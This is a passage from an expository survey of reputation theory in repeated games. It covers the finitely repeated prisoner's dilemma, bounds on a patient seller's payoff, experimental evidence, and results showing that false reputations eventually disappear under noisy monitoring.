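In a game of 10,000 rounds with q = 0.01, both players must therefore help at least 83 per cent of the time. In a game of 100 rounds with the same q, the limit does not guarantee any help. Kreps and colleagues also prove that refusals cannot begin until about 5/q + 3 rounds remain, provided no other equilibrium is better for both players. They acknowledge that these limits are loose. If Row is certain to be tit-for-tat (q = 1), Column would refuse only in the last round, but the formula allows refusals in the last eight.

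Row does help in every round before the end, and each time this lowers its own payoff by 1. It maintains a false reputation in order to keep receiving help, and gives it up when too few rounds remain to make this worthwhile.

Column need not be fooled for the two to cooperate. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Column almost certainly knows that Row is an opportunist, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column acts as if deceived because it also gains. The pretence can continue even if Row knows that Column knows, as long as Column isn't sure that Row knows. It ends only when Row's type is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Backward induction depends just as heavily on common knowledge of which round is last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very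 small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

### Why tit-for-tat?

Kreps and colleagues also considered a less peculiar type of player, who enjoys mutual cooperation and so doesn't want to exploit a partner who cooperates. If only one player might have these preferences, neither ever cooperates. If each player thinks the other might have them, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation, so the possibility of this type doesn't guarantee cooperation as the possibility of a tit-for-tat player does.

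Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that the outcome depends heavily on which type the model assumes. They start from any pattern of play that gives each player more than a one-shot equilibrium does. Each player has a small probability ε of being a "crazy" type, which follows this pattern until somebody departs from it, then plays that equilibrium for the rest of the game. If the game is long enough, opportunists also follow the pattern until the last stretch, and average payoffs come close to those of the pattern.

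The pattern can be as lopsided as the earlier example that left one agent with an average payoff of 0.5. That agent will go along with it only if many rounds remain. At ε = 0.01, by Fudenberg and Maskin's argument, it keeps helping until about 800 rounds remain, compared with about 200 when both agents always help. By choosing a suitable crazy type, a theorist can thus obtain, in a long finite game, almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless one. Fudenberg and Maskin use more elaborate types to extend this result to any two-player game and any payoffs above the minimum each player can secure.

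Their reply is that theorists can still argue about which kinds of irrationality are believable, and accept or reject an equilibrium accordingly. Tit-for-tat is fairly believable by this standard. It is simple, and Kreps and colleagues point out that it won a prisoner's dilemma tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Later work weakens this evidence. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that Axelrod's evolutionary simulation favoured cooperation because it restricted the available strategies, which removed the equilibrium of constant defection. When Nachbar ran simulations without this restriction, cooperation could flourish for long periods but eventually died out.

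Evolution may nevertheless produce a suitable type. *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity* (Guttman, 2003) models a population of opportunists and "reciprocators", who prefer joint cooperation to exploiting their partners. They meet at random to play a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. In the only evolutionary equilibrium, reciprocators cooperate throughout and opportunists cooperate until the last round. Column's suspicion that Row might be a reciprocator is then a correct belief about the population rather than an assumption the theorist adds to get cooperation.

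### When later players have seen earlier games

If the population contains only opportunists, later players might find this out by studying earlier games. In *False Reputation in a Society of Players*, Jackson and Kalai (1997) ask what happens when a new group plays the same finite game each period and can see how all previous groups played.

There are reasons to expect cooperation both to unravel and to recover. Opportunists always refuse in the last round, so later players should learn to expect this and begin refusing one round earlier. Their successors should learn to expect that as well, and so on until cooperation unravels. But once everyone expects refusal from the start, an agent that helps in the first round looks unusual. Its partner may take it for a real tit-for-tat player, which would let opportunists build false reputations again.

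Jackson and Kalai prove that the learning argument is the correct one if the actual players all have ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, or payoffs very close to them, and the initial beliefs give positive probability to societies arbitrarily close to theirs. The probability that a new group refuses in every round then tends to 1. It need not reach 1, because no finite history rules out tit-for-tat types, and opportunists may still help occasionally in the early rounds.

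In one of Jackson and Kalai's examples, either all players are opportunists, or each player is independently an opportunist or a tit-for-tat type with equal probability. A tit-for-tat player whose partner has just helped will help in the last round, while an opportunist will refuse. By Bayes' rule, each such refusal doubles the odds that everyone is an opportunist, so ten of them turn even odds into about 1,000 to 1.

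If half the society does play tit-for-tat, players learn this from the same records. An opportunist can then keep benefiting from being mistaken for a reciprocator, however much history its partner has read. Jackson and Kalai's condition on initial beliefs excludes this case, because a society that draws types independently has no chance of producing only opportunists for ever. They also assume that players can see every earlier game, and leave open what would happen if players saw only the most recent ones.

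### Tests with human players

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, controlled the probability that a partner was a cooperative type in a lending game of eight rounds. In each round a lender decided whether to lend, and the borrower then decided whether to repay. With a small probability, the borrower's payoff was higher for repaying, and otherwise it was higher for keeping the money. In equilibrium, borrowers who would rather keep the money repay at first and default more and more often towards the end.

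Camerer and Weigelt found that people behaved roughly like this. To explain the remaining differences, they proposed a "homemade prior", a belief of about 17 per cent that players would cooperate even when they should not. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior did not shift in the direction the theory predicts, and no such prior could explain why. Under the theory, an opportunist's probability of helping in round 1 of the four-round example depends on its partner's payoffs, not its own.

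Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the prisoner's dilemma itself. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise the design and results in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each participant made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds each, and another played 200 one-shot games. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer following tit-for-tat, with a 50 per cent chance in one group and a 0.1 per cent chance in the other.

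People cooperated most when the computer was a likely partner and least in the one-shot games. The other two groups were in between and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end of the experiment, cooperation in all the ten-round treatments exceeded 60 per cent in round 1, stayed above 50 per cent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 per cent in the last round. This is close to what Kreps and colleagues' model predicts, and the group with the likely computer partner provides the most direct evidence that beliefs about types matter. But a computer that never refuses first also gives people fewer refusals to retaliate against, which would raise cooperation even among people who did not think about their reputations.

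Altruism also plays some part. Andreoni and Miller concluded that people come to the laboratory with a natural tendency to cooperate. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1996), which Embrey and colleagues also review, the cooperation rate was clearly above zero even in one-shot games, where reputation cannot explain it because partners never meet again. The rate was higher in ten-round games, and altruism alone cannot explain that increase.

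A result from Cox and colleagues (2015) is harder to explain by reputation-building. In their version of the game, the players moved one after the other, and some first movers could see how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperation rose when this information was available, even though reducing doubt about the partner's type should weaken cooperation if that doubt sustains it. Cox and colleagues' explanation is that players follow tit-for-tat up to a round chosen in advance and then defect, without thinking about how their partner might be reasoning.

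Slow learning could produce the same pattern of early cooperation and late defection. In a study by Selten and Stoecker (1986), people played 25 games of ten rounds. The average round in which they intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, as if they were discovering backward induction one step at a time. Andreoni and Miller's data seemed to contradict this explanation, because in two of their treatments the average first defection moved later, from before round 2 to after round 5.

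Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) attribute the discrepancy to two kinds of learning that move the average first defection in opposite directions. In their experiment, most people played 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation easier or harder. People gradually adopted threshold strategies, which cooperate until a certain round or until the partner defects, then defect for good. Fewer people defected at the start, which pushed the average first defection later. But among pairs that cooperated in round 1, defection began earlier as people gained experience. In the eight-round game with easier payoffs, the most common round for the first defection came one round earlier for every ten games played.

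Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person and simulated many more games to see where this would lead. In the eight-round game with easier payoffs, round-1 cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a very long time, and some cooperation remained after 1,000 games, although it was still declining. In the other three treatments it soon fell below 10 per cent. When they removed the most cooperative people from the simulations, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster. Giving the same simulated people the harder payoffs made a much bigger difference. These findings fit slow learning better than a reputation effect that depends on a few committed cooperators.

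However, the simulations extrapolate from at most 30 games per person, and longer experience may not lead to complete unravelling. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Players initially began defecting earlier as they gained experience, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, even when this lowered their earnings considerably. With so many conditional cooperators, players are right to expect to meet one, and Jackson and Kalai's theorem gives no reason to think that experience will change that expectation.

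## A patient seller facing a stream of buyers

The outcome of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round depends heavily on which commitment types the players consider possible, but these matter much less when one patient agent faces a long line of partners who each appear only once. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that such an agent can secure nearly the payoff it would get by publicly binding itself to the action of its choice, as long as its partners give some probability, however small, to its already being bound to that action.

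Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the result with a seller who meets a new buyer in every round. The buyer orders either a customised product, which is a good choice only if the seller does honest work, or a standard one. At the same time, the seller decides whether to do honest work or cut corners. Every buyer knows what the seller did in all earlier rounds. The table lists the seller's payoff first.

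| | Buyer trusts (customised) | Buyer distrusts (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Cutting corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller always earns 1 more by cutting corners. A buyer who expects honest work with probability p gets 3p from the customised product and 1 + p from the standard one, so the buyer trusts the seller if p is above 1/2. In a single sale, the seller cuts corners, the buyer distrusts the seller, and both get 1. If everyone knows that the seller is an opportunist, a patient seller's average payoff in the repeated game can be anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium.

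### Why distrust runs out

Suppose instead that buyers assign a prior probability of 0.01 to a commitment type that always does honest work. Take any Nash equilibrium of this game, and suppose an opportunist did honest work in every round.

Let μ be the posterior for the commitment type before some round, and let p be the probability that the buyer gives to honest work in that round, taking all possible types into account. The commitment type is certain to do honest work. By Bayes' rule, honest work therefore changes the posterior to

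μ′ = μ/p.

Since p is at most 1, the posterior never falls while the seller stays honest. A buyer distrusts the seller only when p is 1/2 or less, so honest work in that round at least doubles the posterior. Six doublings take it from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1, so at most six buyers can distrust a seller who is always honest. In general, if buyers trust the seller whenever p is above q, the number of distrustful rounds is at most log μ₀/log q, where μ₀ is the prior.

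The seller does worst if these rounds come first, because discounting gives early payoffs the most weight. An always-honest seller would then get 0 in the first six rounds and 2 in every later round, for an average payoff of 2δ⁶. An opportunist can also choose to always be honest, so its payoff in every equilibrium must be at least 2δ⁶.

| Prior for the honest type | Most distrustful rounds | Bound at δ = 0.9 | Bound at δ = 0.99 | Bound at δ = 0.999 |
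|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

The seller can get at least 1 by cutting corners in every round, so the theorem's bound is useful only when it exceeds 1. With a prior of 0.01, that requires δ above about 0.89. If the seller is very patient, even a tiny prior is enough, because dividing the prior by 10,000 adds only 13 rounds in which buyers distrust the seller.

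Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the same proof and a matching upper bound for equilibria in which the seller doesn't randomise. In this example, both bounds approach 2 as δ approaches 1, so the folk theorem's range of possible payoffs shrinks to almost a single number.

The bound also holds however many other types buyers consider possible. It depends only on their prior for the honest type, so adding one of Fudenberg and Maskin's "crazy" types would not change it. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 9*) adds that the argument does not need a full equilibrium. Buyers can be wrong about what an opportunist does, as long as they respond sensibly to some strategy that a rational opportunist might use.

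The favoured action need not be cooperative, so reputation leads a seller towards honest work only if a public commitment to honest work would benefit the seller. Wolitzky also describes a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. The store gets −1 from fighting a competitor, 0 from accommodating it, and more than 1 whenever a competitor stays away. The store would most like to commit to fighting, and the theorem guarantees a patient store nearly the full payoff from a reputation for aggression.

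### When buyers see only the results

Buyers often see how a product turned out but not how hard the seller worked on it. Suppose a product turns out well with probability 2/3 if the seller works honestly and 1/3 if the seller cuts corners. A run of bad luck can lower an honest seller's reputation, so the doubling argument fails. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) proved that a patient seller can still secure nearly the same payoff if the results allow buyers to distinguish its strategies statistically.

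Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, derived explicit bounds using relative entropy, which measures how badly a forecast q performs when the true probabilities are p:

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

Relative entropy is zero if the forecast is correct and positive otherwise. The proof, as Mailath and Samuelson present it, begins with the buyers' forecast of the whole sequence of results. This forecast is a weighted average of the probabilities under the different types, with weight μ₀ on the honest type, so the probability q it gives any sequence is at least μ₀ times p, the probability under constant honest work. The ratio p/q therefore never exceeds 1/μ₀, and the relative entropy is at most ln(1/μ₀), or 4.6 for a prior of 0.01.

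The relative entropy of a sequence is also the sum of the expected errors in its successive rounds. So if the seller is always honest, the buyers' expected errors add up to at most 4.6, however many rounds they play.

Each distrustful round adds at least a fixed amount to this total. A buyer who thinks honest work has a probability of 1/2 expects a good result with probability 1/2, when the true probability is 2/3. That forecast has an error of (2/3)ln(4/3) + (1/3)ln(2/3), or about 0.057, and a more pessimistic forecast has a larger one. The expected number of distrustful rounds is therefore at most 4.6/0.057, or about 81. If buyers saw the work itself, the smallest error would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the limit would be about 6.6 rounds, in line with the earlier limit of six.

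The seller's average payoff is then at least 2[1 − 81(1 − δ)]. This is 1.84 at δ = 0.999 but only 0.37 at δ = 0.99, where perfect monitoring guaranteed 1.88, so noise makes the guarantee much weaker unless the seller is extremely patient. But reputation also achieves more here. Mailath and Samuelson point out that if buyers knew this seller was an opportunist, it would cut corners in every round of the only equilibrium and earn 1, however patient it was.

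### A high payoff without proof of honesty

The bound comes from what the seller could earn by always being honest. It does not show that the seller chooses to be honest or that buyers learn the seller's type.

Suppose the only possible types are the honest type and the opportunist, and buyers see the work itself. If buyers would never trust the seller again after it cut corners, an opportunist with a δ of at least 1/2 does best by being honest in every round. All buyers then trust it from the start, but the posterior for the honest type stays at 0.01, as in the earlier case of perfect imitation. In Wolitzky's terms, honest conduct convinces buyers that the seller will act honestly, which is all the seller needs, but not that the seller is committed to doing so.

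The seller may also do better with a less honest reputation. Mailath and Samuelson consider a commitment type that does honest work with probability 2/3. A buyer who expects this will still trust the seller. The seller's average payoff rises from 2 to 2⅓ because it cuts corners on a third of its orders, while the buyer's falls from 3 to 2, slightly more than the 1⅔ it would get from the standard product. Buyers take longer to recognise this pattern, with up to 81 distrustful rounds on average even if they see the work itself. But at δ = 0.999, a prior of 0.01 for this type guarantees the seller about 2.17, more than it could get from perfect honesty.

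A seller can keep its advantage even after buyers learn that it is an opportunist. Suppose that in every round buyers also receive an outside signal, unrelated to the seller's conduct, that identifies its type correctly 60 per cent of the time. They eventually become almost certain that they face an opportunist. Mailath and Samuelson's formula implies that a very patient seller can still secure a payoff of about 1.77. If buyers expected it to cut corners, honest work would surprise them so much that the posterior probability of the honest type would rise sharply, and this cannot happen too often. The guaranteed payoff falls below 1 once the signals are correct about 70 per cent of the time.

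Sometimes buyers care about the seller's type for its own sake. In Wolitzky's example, a restaurant's customers want a cook who is both skilled and hard-working. Years of hard work will convince them that the cook will keep working hard, but not necessarily that the cook is skilled. In general, the payoff guarantee then fails. It still holds in cases like this one if customers choose only whether to come and skill makes hard work relatively more attractive to the cook, so that effort is also evidence of skill.

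The guarantee also concerns the payoff expected at the start of the game, which for any fixed δ depends mostly on the early rounds. When monitoring is noisy, an opportunist can earn this payoff and still lose its reputation in the long run.

### When distrust hides the evidence

In the main example, a distrustful buyer still buys the standard product, so the seller can prove the buyer wrong by working hard on it. The seller has no such opportunity if distrustful buyers stay away. This can happen in another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, where the buyer first decides whether to buy. If the buyer does, honest work gives each side 1, while cutting corners gives the seller 2 and the buyer −1. If not, both get 0 and nobody learns what the seller would have done.

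There is then an equilibrium in which no one ever buys, even though the seller may be the honest type. Each buyer expects the seller to cut corners, so no sale takes place that could change the next buyer's mind. Levine and Fudenberg's original theorem gives a weaker bound for cases where different strategies look the same to the other players, and here that bound is zero. Askers in Lee's game who give up on a neighbour are in much the same position, since they never see the answers it would have given.

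Distrust can also put the seller out of business. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that can end permanently after any round, and finds that the rules for ending them can distort the standard payoff predictions. Suppose each round with a distrustful buyer carries a one in five chance that the seller closes. A seller who needed six of these rounds to win buyers over would survive them only 26 per cent of the time, and patience would not improve those odds.

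### Keeping promises

Always doing honest work may be a poor rule for a firm if the cost of that work changes. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives an example in which only the firm knows its current cost. If buyers trust the firm, honest work gives it 1 when the cost is low and −1 when the cost is high, while cutting corners always gives it 2. If buyers don't trust the firm and it cuts corners, it gets 0. If the cost is low 75 per cent of the time, a firm with a reputation for constant honest work may average only 0.5. It would average 0.75 if it could do honest work when the cost was low and openly offer low quality when the cost was high.

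A reputation for keeping promises might make this possible. Before each sale, the firm announces what it will do. The honest type freely chooses what to announce and always does it, while an opportunist can do something else. Later buyers see only whether the firm has kept its word.

The possibility that the firm is an honest type does not guarantee cooperation. In one equilibrium, buyers take any promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is an opportunist. Both types therefore promise only low quality and deliver it, so buyers learn nothing about which type they face. No buyer ever trusts the firm, and its payoff is 0.

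This equilibrium disappears if, on rare occasions, the firm has only one of the two actions available. For instance, an inspection may rule out cutting corners, or an illness may rule out good work. An honest firm that can only deliver high quality has to promise it, so buyers can no longer treat the promise as near-certain evidence of dishonesty. Each time the firm keeps a promise that a buyer doubted, the posterior probability that it is honest rises by at least a certain factor, so the earlier counting argument applies. If each restriction occurs 1 per cent of the time, Fudenberg and colleagues' formula guarantees a patient firm about 0.73 in the example, close to the ideal 0.75.

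### Building trust in order to betray it

An opportunist may instead plan to exploit its reputation. Joel Sobel's 1985 theory of credibility is an early model of this kind. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2019) groups it with theories in which some types follow a fixed strategy and others build a reputation by imitating them.

This example shows when an imitator should stop imitating. An adviser will advise a client on four decisions, with stakes of 1, 2, 10 and 3. The client believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is a friend, who always tells the truth, and a 20 per cent chance that the adviser is an enemy, who gains whatever the client loses. The client wins the stake by following true advice and loses it by following false advice. After one lie, the client ignores the adviser.

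| The enemy first lies about | Its total payoff |
|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 1 |
| Decision 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Decision 3 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| Decision 4 | 3 − 1 − 2 − 10 = −10 |

The enemy tells the truth on the first two decisions and lies on the third, when 10 is at stake. The client can work this out but still follows the third piece of advice, because doing so gives an 80 per cent chance of winning 10 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10. The first two answers don't change these odds, since a friend and an enemy would both have told the truth.

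If buyers have short memories, the seller can repeat the betrayal. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) in which buyers see only the seller's most recent actions, and the seller gains more from exploiting a buyer who trusts it more. Trust grows with the time since the last exploitation. Once the visible record is clean, the seller exploits the next buyer, and the cycle starts again.

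### When every seller is tempted

In the models above, at least one type resists the temptation to cheat. Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, asks what reputation can achieve when everyone knows that every type of seller would gain by cheating. If the buyer stays away, both sides get 0. If the buyer trusts the seller, the seller gets 1 by cheating and 1 − θ by working honestly, where θ is the cost of the work. Only the seller knows θ, which never changes.

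Suppose the seller's cost θ is either 0.2 or 0.6, and a buyer gains as much from honest work as it loses from cheating. Buyers then trust the seller only if they expect honest work at least half the time. If they knew θ, they would trust the seller only in rounds where it might do honest work. Doing honest work in all those rounds would therefore be one of the seller's best plans, so it could earn at most 1 − θ, which is 0.8 with the low cost and 0.4 with the high one.

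Uncertainty about θ leaves the low-cost seller's maximum unchanged but helps the high-cost seller, which can imitate it. By Pei's formula, a patient high-cost seller can earn up to about

(1 − 0.5 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.62.

The first factor, 0.7, is what the high-cost seller would earn if every buyer trusted it and it worked honestly half the time. The second, about 0.89, is the share of rounds in which buyers trust it. Buyers cannot trust it in every round, because the low-cost seller could then earn 0.9 by working honestly half the time, which is more than its maximum of 0.8. If the low-cost seller's cost were close to zero, the second factor would approach 1 and the high-cost seller could earn almost 0.7.

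Pei constructs equilibria that come close to these payoffs. The seller's reputation is the posterior probability that its cost is low. At first, buyers trust the seller and both types sometimes cheat, but the low-cost type cheats less often, so honest work improves the seller's reputation and cheating damages it. When its reputation is almost perfect, a high-cost seller cheats for certain, then begins to rebuild it. These cycles end once the seller has cheated too often or reached a perfect reputation. After that, buyers learn nothing more, and in each round the seller either works honestly or makes no sale.

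The high-cost seller cannot cheat every time, because buyers would recognise this after a limited number of rounds and stop trusting it. This follows from the same reasoning that limits distrust of an honest seller. The 2019 draft also derives limits on how often each type cheats in the long run. In the example, the low-cost seller does honest work in at least about half the rounds in which buyers trust it, and the high-cost seller in at most about half.

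The seller therefore does honest work for many buyers, even though it would rather cheat, and cheats others just when they trust it. But Pei's result concerns the seller's best equilibria and doesn't rule out equilibria with low payoffs. Adding a commitment type wouldn't rule them out either, since buyers who stay away see no evidence of how the seller behaves.

### When the partner is patient too

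A one-time buyer who expects honest work can safely trust the seller, because the buyer will be gone before later consequences arrive, but a long-term client has to consider how the seller will react. In an example that Mailath and Samuelson adapt from Schmidt (1993), a supplier delivers or withholds, and a client cooperates, plays safe or squeezes the supplier for better terms. The supplier's payoff is listed first.

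| | Client cooperates | Client plays safe | Client squeezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier delivers** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Supplier withholds** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The client's best response to delivery is to cooperate. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the supplier is an opportunist, a 10 per cent chance that it always delivers, and a 10 per cent chance that it is an "enforcer". An enforcer delivers as long as the client alternates between cooperating and squeezing, but withholds for ever if the client breaks this pattern.

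In one equilibrium the client alternates, and all three types of supplier deliver in every round. The client averages 9.5. If it cooperated in a round meant for squeezing, it would have a 90 per cent chance of getting 10 from then on and a 10 per cent chance of getting at most 1, an average of no more than 9.1. It therefore keeps squeezing, and the supplier averages 1.5. The client is certain that the supplier will deliver, but while it sticks to the pattern it cannot learn whether the supplier would still deliver if the squeezing stopped.

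Schmidt found that the supplier avoids this problem if the action it wants to be known for already holds the client to the lowest payoff the client can be forced to accept, because the client then has nothing to fear from a change in the supplier's behavior. The result requires a supplier much more patient than its client, and it doesn't help in the example, where delivery gives the client its highest payoff. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a lower bound on a player's payoff when the partner is also long-lived. Like Levine and Fudenberg's bound, it holds whatever other types the partner considers possible, but it is generally lower.

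When both players are equally patient, reputation can fail even if they want the same thing. Wolitzky presents a game from Cripps and Thomas (1997) in which each player gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. Some equilibria leave both with payoffs close to 0, even though either player could try to establish B by repeating it. Greater patience makes a player willing to spend more rounds convincing its partner, but it also makes the partner harder to convince.

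Atakan and Ekmekci (2014), in *Reputation in Repeated Moral Hazard Games*, found conditions under which a patient player can secure its highest possible payoff against an equally patient partner. This is the most it can get while leaving the partner at least what the partner could secure alone. They assume that:

- the partner sees the player's actions perfectly, but the player sees only a noisy signal of the partner's, and any signal can follow any action;
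- at the player's highest payoff, the partner gets strictly more than the player could hold it down to with a fixed action;
- the partner gives some probability to a suitable commitment type, whose strategy would earn the player this highest payoff and make it costly for the partner not to respond well;
- only the player's type is uncertain.

Noise helps because it reveals how the player reacts to apparent disobedience. In the supplier example, a supplier with noisy information would eventually mistake an obedient client for a disobedient one, and an enforcer would then withhold for ever. If the supplier keeps delivering through many such mistakes, the client can learn, without ever departing from the pattern, that the supplier is almost certainly not an enforcer. An earlier draft, *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2009), shows that the amount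 of noise can be arbitrarily small. In games like this one, a type that delivers every time is suitable. Other games need a much more complicated type, which reviews the partner's record and rewards or punishes the partner accordingly.

The result does not hold when both players' types are uncertain. Each may then hold out in the hope that the other will give in first. *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation* (Forges and Salomon, 2014) constructs such equilibria for two players who choose whether to contribute to a public good, when neither knows whether the other is "normal" or "greedy".

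## Noisy evidence and the loss of false reputations

The guarantee for a patient seller covers its expected payoff at the start of the game, not what eventually happens to its reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunist cannot pass for an honest type forever if buyers see only noisy signals of its conduct. Buyers eventually become almost certain that they face an opportunist, and play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows this from the start.

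### Why the pretence breaks down

Cripps and colleagues' main example has the same payoffs as the earlier seller example, so the seller gains 1 in every round by working carelessly. Suppose again that a product turns out well with probability 2/3 after honest work and 1/3 after careless work. The seller is either an honest type or an opportunist. Buyers see all past orders and results, but never the work itself.

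The theorem relies on three conditions. First, every result must be possible whatever the seller does, so that no single result proves what the seller did. Second, the frequencies of results over many rounds must let buyers distinguish the seller's actions. Third, buyers must have a unique best response to the honest type, and honest work must not be an opportunist's best response to that behavior. The example meets the third condition because buyers strictly prefer to trust an honest seller, and an opportunist would rather cheat a trusting buyer.

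Buyers' beliefs about the seller's type converge. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the seller is an opportunist but the posterior for the honest type converges to a value above zero. Once the posterior has converged, new results barely move it. If the posterior is 0.5 and buyers expect opportunists always to cut corners, a good result raises it to 0.67 and a bad one lowers it to 0.33. If they expect opportunists to cut corners on one order in ten, it moves only to 0.51 or 0.48. It stops moving only if buyers expect the same work from both types.

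Buyers who expect both types of seller to work honestly trust the seller, and they keep trusting it after a bad result because they blame bad luck. The seller can predict this because it knows everything the buyers know, as well as its own past actions.

Cutting corners saves the seller 1 and raises the probability of a bad result by 1/3, so honest work is worthwhile only if a bad result would lower the present value of the seller's later payoffs by at least 3. Each distrustful buyer costs the seller 2, so the loss would have to equal at least one and a half rounds of trust. Once buyers trust the seller whatever the results, a bad result no longer lowers its later payoffs, so the opportunist cuts corners, contrary to what buyers were assumed to expect.

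Opportunists must therefore cheat often enough to leave statistical evidence, although that evidence may take a long time to build up. If an opportunist cuts corners on every order, about 20 results typically reduce the odds that it is honest by a factor of 100. If it cuts corners on one order in ten, the same reduction takes about 1,900 results.

Under perfect monitoring, the first careless job would expose the opportunist, so the threat of permanent distrust could keep it honest forever. When monitoring is noisy, buyers cannot identify an opportunist from a single lapse, but they eventually can from many small ones. The theorem also applies under perfect monitoring if the commitment type randomises, because each action is then a noisy sign of the seller's type. An opportunist therefore cannot permanently pass for a type that does honest work two-thirds of the time, even if buyers see all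 its work.

Cripps and colleagues extend the result to many commitment types and, under further conditions, to a long-lived partner. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) covers sellers who cannot work out what buyers believe about them.

### Early gains and late losses

In this example, a sufficiently patient opportunist begins with a long stretch of mostly honest work, while buyers trust it. Honest work with trust gives the seller 2 and the buyer 3. Cooperation ends once buyers learn that the seller is an opportunist, because a known opportunist cuts corners in every round of the only equilibrium, and both sides then get 1.

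More informative results would allow some cooperation to survive. Suppose that honest work succeeds with probability 0.9, careless work succeeds with probability 0.2, and δ is 0.9. In one equilibrium, a seller known to be an opportunist does honest work half the time. Buyers always trust the seller after a good result and trust it about 21 per cent of the time after a bad one. The seller's average payoff is about 1.86, and each buyer's expected payoff is 1.5. A reputation for doing honest work exactly half the time can therefore last, since an opportunist could behave this way even if everyone knew its type. The theorem does not rule this out because buyers are indifferent between trusting and distrusting such a seller.

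But buyers who discover that the seller is an opportunist can still lose all trust. Cripps and colleagues show that, under a technical continuity condition, some equilibria almost certainly end in permanent corner-cutting and distrust.

The eventual loss of reputation does not contradict the payoff guarantee. At δ = 0.999, a seller that earned 2 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 1 in every later round would have an average payoff of 1.99, because the later rounds carry less than 1 per cent of the weight. The guarantee gives the patience a seller needs for a fixed buyers' prior, while the impermanence theorem holds the seller's patience fixed and follows the posterior as it falls. By the earlier formula, the guarantee at δ = 0.999 becomes worthless when the posterior drops below about 5 in 10 trillion. A lucky run of good results can still raise the posterior for a while.

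The long run matters more to late buyers, and to a planner who cares about buyers in every period, than to the seller. Cripps and colleagues point out that it also matters to an outside observer who doesn't know how long a relationship has lasted.

### When both sides are pretending

In *Sequential Disappearance of Reputations in Two-Sided Incomplete-Information Games*, Özdoğan (2010) considers two long-lived players who each have a false reputation. In one application, a bank reports on its own finances and a regulator decides how carefully to audit it.

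| | Regulator is lax | Regulator is diligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank is truthful** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Bank is untruthful** | 3, 0 | −1, 1 |

The bank might be a virtuous type that is always truthful, and the regulator might be a tough type that is always diligent. Neither sees the other's actions clearly. The bank's information is unreliable, so a truthful report can be wrong. The bank sees only whether an audit took place, and a lax regulator sometimes carries one out.

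The regulator loses its false reputation first. If the bank's belief that the regulator might be tough never faded, the bank would have to expect diligence from both types, and so would tell the truth. But an opportunistic regulator gains 1 by being lax with a truthful bank, so it would be lax, and over time the bank would learn its type from the frequency of audits.

The bank has no such temptation while it expects diligence, since lying would then lower its payoff from 0 to −1. Once the bank is almost sure that the regulator is an opportunist, it can exploit the regulator's belief that the bank might be virtuous. A regulator that still expected the truth would be lax, and the bank would then gain 1 by lying. The bank's reputation therefore disappears as well. Özdoğan finds that the reputations disappear uniformly across equilibria, so there is a single date by which both are probably close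 to zero, whichever equilibrium the players are in. Özdoğan Atabay (2014) reports the same result in the published version, *Disappearance of reputations in two-sided incomplete-information games*.

The argument requires that exactly one player would want to depart from the pair of committed actions. Özdoğan gives an example where this condition fails and false reputations may last.

Learning each other's types need not make these players worse off. Both are long-lived, so a version of the folk theorem applies once the types are known. If they are patient enough, they can come close to the payoffs of 2 and 3 from truthful reports and lax auditing, which are better for both than the payoffs from truthful reports and constant diligence. The theorem also allows much worse outcomes.

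### Types that change

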